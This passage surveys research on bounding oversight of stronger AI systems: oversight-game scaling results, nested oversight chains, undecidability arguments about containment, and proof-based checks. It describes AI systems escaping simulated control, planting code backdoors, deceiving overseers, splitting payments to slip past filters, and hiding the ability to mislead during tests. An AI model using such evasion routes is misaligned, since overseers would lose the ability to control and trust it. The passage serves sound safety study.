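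Because real data may not include both plateaus, the researchers compared a straight line for each oversight game with versions that had a lower plateau, an upper plateau or both. They chose between these using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. The table describes the four games and gives the researchers' estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 general points above the overseer.

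| Game | What the Guard must do | Effect of a higher general rating | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help to identify a hidden enemy | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program has been altered to fail on a chosen input | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
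| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points above chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. It is far higher than the estimates for the other games, where random players almost never win.

The result for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks from the slopes. Stronger models succeeded more often because more of their altered programs worked, meaning that they passed the ordinary tests and failed on the chosen input. Among the programs that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard. Engels and colleagues also note that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person.

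The slopes matter because oversight can become harder even when the gap in general ability stays constant. Suppose a Guard gains half a game point for each general point and a Houdini gains a full one. If both improve by 400 general points, the Guard loses 200 game points relative to the Houdini. If the game was even before, the Guard now wins 24% of the time. A bound on oversight would therefore have to depend on the level of capability as well as the gap.

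### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table already assume the best use of nested oversight. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. If a total gap of G is divided into n equal steps, each overseer faces a gap of only G/n. However, every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities.

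In a game that favours Guards by 600 points, a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 97% of the time. If the target is 800 general points above the first overseer, and each general point is worth one game point to both sides, then splitting the gap into n equal steps gives each Guard an advantage of 600 − 800/n points.

| Steps | General gap per step | Success per step | Success of the whole chain |
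|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% |
| 10 | 80 | 95% | 61% |
| 20 | 40 | 96% | 46% |

Four steps are best here. Adding steps narrows the gap at each one, which makes it easier, but no step can succeed more than 97% of the time, so adding more eventually lowers the overall chance of success. Engels and colleagues find the best number by calculating that overall chance for every number of steps from 1 to 20. They also prove that when the game strongly favours Guards and both slopes are 1, the best number approaches G × ln(10)/400, where G is the gap. For a gap of 800, this is about 4.6.

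If the game doesn't favour Guards at all, extra steps only reduce the chance of success. With a gap of 400 and no advantage for either side, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. Backdoor Code falls between these cases. Two steps are best at moderate gaps, but the Houdinis' steeper slope eventually cancels the Guards' initial advantage, and a single step is best again at large gaps.

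None of these figures is a proven bound. They come from lines fitted to 14 models whose general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The estimates for a gap of 400 assume that the lines continue beyond that range without leveling off. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps. Their formula treats the steps as independent, but successive overseers may tend to miss the same errors.

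The formula also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. In the experiments, the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and catching such a model in one game doesn't make it a reliable Guard in the next. No people acted as Guards in these experiments.

Each game also fixes the amount of oversight. In Backdoor Code, for instance, the Guard judges each program five times and the majority verdict is used. The results therefore show how success changes with capability at constant oversight, whereas B(c) is the amount of oversight that level c requires. To estimate B(c), researchers would have to repeat the games with different numbers of judgments and see how many each gap requires, if any number is enough.

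Engels and colleagues compare their results with safety rules in other industries, such as a limit of one reactor core damage event in 10,000 years. They also calculate how long control would last if a chain had to succeed repeatedly and a single failure were permanent. With a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 rounds, or less than six years if a company trained a new system this way every month.

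### The argument that no procedure can check every system

These curves cover a limited range of capability. A bound for arbitrary capability would have to cover every system that could exist, and some researchers argue that computer science already rules this out. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give the best-known version. Together with a claim that Yampolskiy defends, their argument has five premises:

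1. Containing AI systems requires a procedure that decides, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt.
3. A procedure that decided the question of harm would also decide the question of halting.
4. A superintelligent system could run any program on any input.
5. Anything less than a complete guarantee is not enough.

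Alan Turing proved the second premise in 1936. Suppose a perfect predictor of halting existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it halts and halting otherwise. The prediction would be wrong in both cases, so no perfect predictor exists.

For the third premise, Alfonseca and colleagues describe a program that runs a second program, which can't affect the outside world, and then does something harmful if and only if the second program halts. For instance, a program might look for a counterexample to an unproven conjecture about whole numbers and empty a company's bank account if it finds one. Anyone who could tell whether this program is dangerous could also tell whether the conjecture is true.

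Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the undecidability of halting to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that, by this theorem, no general procedure can recognise superintelligence. Nobody could therefore determine the capability level of every system from its code alone.

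Premises 2 and 3 are mathematically secure, so the dispute is about the others. Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume the fourth by defining a superintelligent machine as one that can simulate any other computer and takes the state of the world as its input. The fifth is closest to Yampolskiy's position. He considers the worst case the most informative because it sets a lower bound on the resources needed for safety. He also argues that researchers should show that a problem is solvable before investing in solving it, and says he knows of no proof that people can control advanced AI.

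### Checking particular systems instead

CSER, a centre at the University of Cambridge that studies existential risks, points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. For example, a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also disputes the fourth premise, because engineers could build a very capable AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It accepts that such a system might still be too complex to predict in practice.

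Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Engineers already prove that certain restricted programs are correct, including some that schedule trains, but the researchers think such restrictions would make a system useless against problems like epidemics and climate change. They do allow for approximate checks, which they say could at best achieve "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is a large concession because bounds on oversight usually allow some probability of failure δ. However, an error rate measured on typical programs may be misleading if the system can choose programs that deceive the checker.

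*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, under general conditions, impossibility results for perfect safety still apply when any small error is tolerated. This holds only under substantial conditions, because for the reviewer who is wrong 11% of the time, accepting a small risk of error raises the capacity from zero to about half a bit per verdict.

Another reply is to require whoever wants to run a program to supply a proof that it is safe. The overseer refuses any program without one. A computer can check the proof mechanically, even if finding it took a far more capable system. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the overseer no longer has to accept every safe program. If the conjecture in the bank account example is true, the program is harmless, but the overseer will refuse it until someone proves it harmless.

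*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensure that the systems always halt. If inputs have a fixed length, someone could in principle test such a system on every input, but this is infeasible in practice because a 100-word text of 4,800 bits has about 10¹⁴⁴⁵ possible values.

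One proposal is to filter the AI system's outputs. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. Every output then satisfies the judge, but filtering requires extra computation and reduces accuracy somewhat. The difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

A filter on single outputs can also fail when an agent acts repeatedly. If the filter blocks payments above $500, an agent can still send $600 as two payments of $300. In the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps an agent can take before it must enter one of a few final states that it can never leave. They think a group of specialists could carefully examine each state if there were about 32 of them. The human work would then stay constant, but the agent could no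 longer do tasks that need more steps than the limit allows. Examining the final states also doesn't rule out harm before the agent reaches one.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that halting shifts the difficulty of verification without removing it. One fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, although the computation may be too large to carry out. But no procedure can check a safety property across all finite systems, and a system that rewrites its own code might become any of them.

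He also proves that no procedure can decide, for every system, whether the next self-modification will leave its safety status unchanged. The theorem requires that the modification can turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one. He applies Rice's theorem to the property "safe both before and after the change, or unsafe both before and after". The result does not apply if developers permit only modifications that preserve safety, though this restriction also excludes some improvements.

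Gumbau Mezquita argues that any finite chain of AI supervisors leaves the top one unverified, because an adequate supervisor of a general AI system must itself be a general, self-modifying system. But a proof checker can be a short program that never changes, and it can check proofs from systems much more capable than itself. A chain that ends in such a checker has no unverified general AI system at the top.

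Another of his theorems states that if a checker accepts any system whose observed behaviour is correct, a system can fool it forever by misbehaving only on inputs the checker doesn't observe. This applies to checkers that test behaviour on finitely many inputs, but not to those that read code or proofs. For example, if a program compares every payment with a $500 limit before sending it, a short proof can cover infinitely many possible requests without testing any of them.

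### The price of refusing

If safety is the only requirement, B(c) is zero at every level of capability, because an overseer can prevent all harm by refusing every program, which requires no information about them. A bound on oversight therefore means little unless the system must also be useful, for instance by completing at least 90% of the safe tasks people give it.

Each restriction has a different drawback. According to Gumbau Mezquita, requiring proofs blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long, and limiting how far ahead an agent plans keeps it from considering long-term consequences. Making a system stop after every modification until a check is complete slows it down, but letting it continue means it acts for a while without having been checked.

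*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) suggests how much a strict rule might refuse, though for a property much narrower than safety. One of its certificates concerns how sensitive a system's numerical representation of a text is to edits. The condition for this certificate held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries designed to cause trouble. A company that required the certificate would refuse at least 700 of 1,000 such queries. If it sent those 700 to a person who answers 60 an hour, the refusals would add nearly 12 hours of work to the demand for oversight.

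### What a measure of capability would have to capture

At least four quantities affect the control and query bounds. The table shows how strongly each can affect the oversight required, using examples from earlier sections.

| What increases | Example | Oversight required |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A system with growing deviations runs ten times as fast | Ten times as many bits per hour |
| Error growth | Deviations grow by 2% per step instead of 1% | About twice as many bits per step |
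| Variety of new situations | Describing a state takes five numbers instead of one | Questions in 32% of a million rounds instead of 3%, in the known upper bound |
| Ability to mislead | A reviewer catches 20% of errors instead of 65% | Review of all outputs instead of 31%, for an agent that gets 75% of tasks right |

The number of steps an agent takes per hour and the rate at which its deviations grow per step can move in opposite directions. An agent that takes 100 steps an hour, with deviations that grow by 2% per step, needs about 2.9 bits of feedback an hour. A successor that takes 1,000 steps an hour needs only 1.4 bits if its deviations grow by 0.1% per step, but 14 bits if they grow by 1%. Both versions of the successor might get the same score on a general test.

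A general Elo rating tracks these quantities poorly. Running the same model on faster computers doesn't change its answers, so its rating should hardly change. The rating also comes from people's preferences between answers, which reveal little about how errors grow over a long task. Engels and colleagues suspect that some of the irregularities in their counting game arose because Chatbot Arena partly measures how well models please people. In their oversight games, models with higher general ratings were better at deceiving others in Mafia but not much better at arguing as debaters. A Houdini rating more directly measures the ability to mislead, though only in one game and against the Guards tested.

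Another common measure is task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. It counts the person's time, so it is the same whether an agent finishes an eight-hour task in ten minutes or takes all day. It might be a better guide to errors, because long tasks usually require a system to notice and fix its own mistakes. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, a system that completes half of eight-hour tasks would complete 99% of seven-minute tasks. An overseer who tolerates a 1% risk of failure between checks would then check after every seven minutes' worth of human work. Doubling the task length would halve the number of checks for the same amount of work.

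This calculation assumes that failures are accidents and that the overseer recognises them. Task length doesn't measure whether a system could hide a failure. Longer tasks probably also involve more new situations, but how many depends on where people use the system. The same model may get the same few kinds of request every day in an accounts department and unfamiliar cases every hour in a hospital, so a score for the model alone can't reflect this difference.

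Researchers could measure each of the four quantities in successive models and fit it to a general capability score, as Engels and colleagues did with game ratings. Speed would be easy to measure, and planted faults could show how some errors grow. The ability to mislead would be the hardest to measure, because a model that misleads well might hide that ability during the test.
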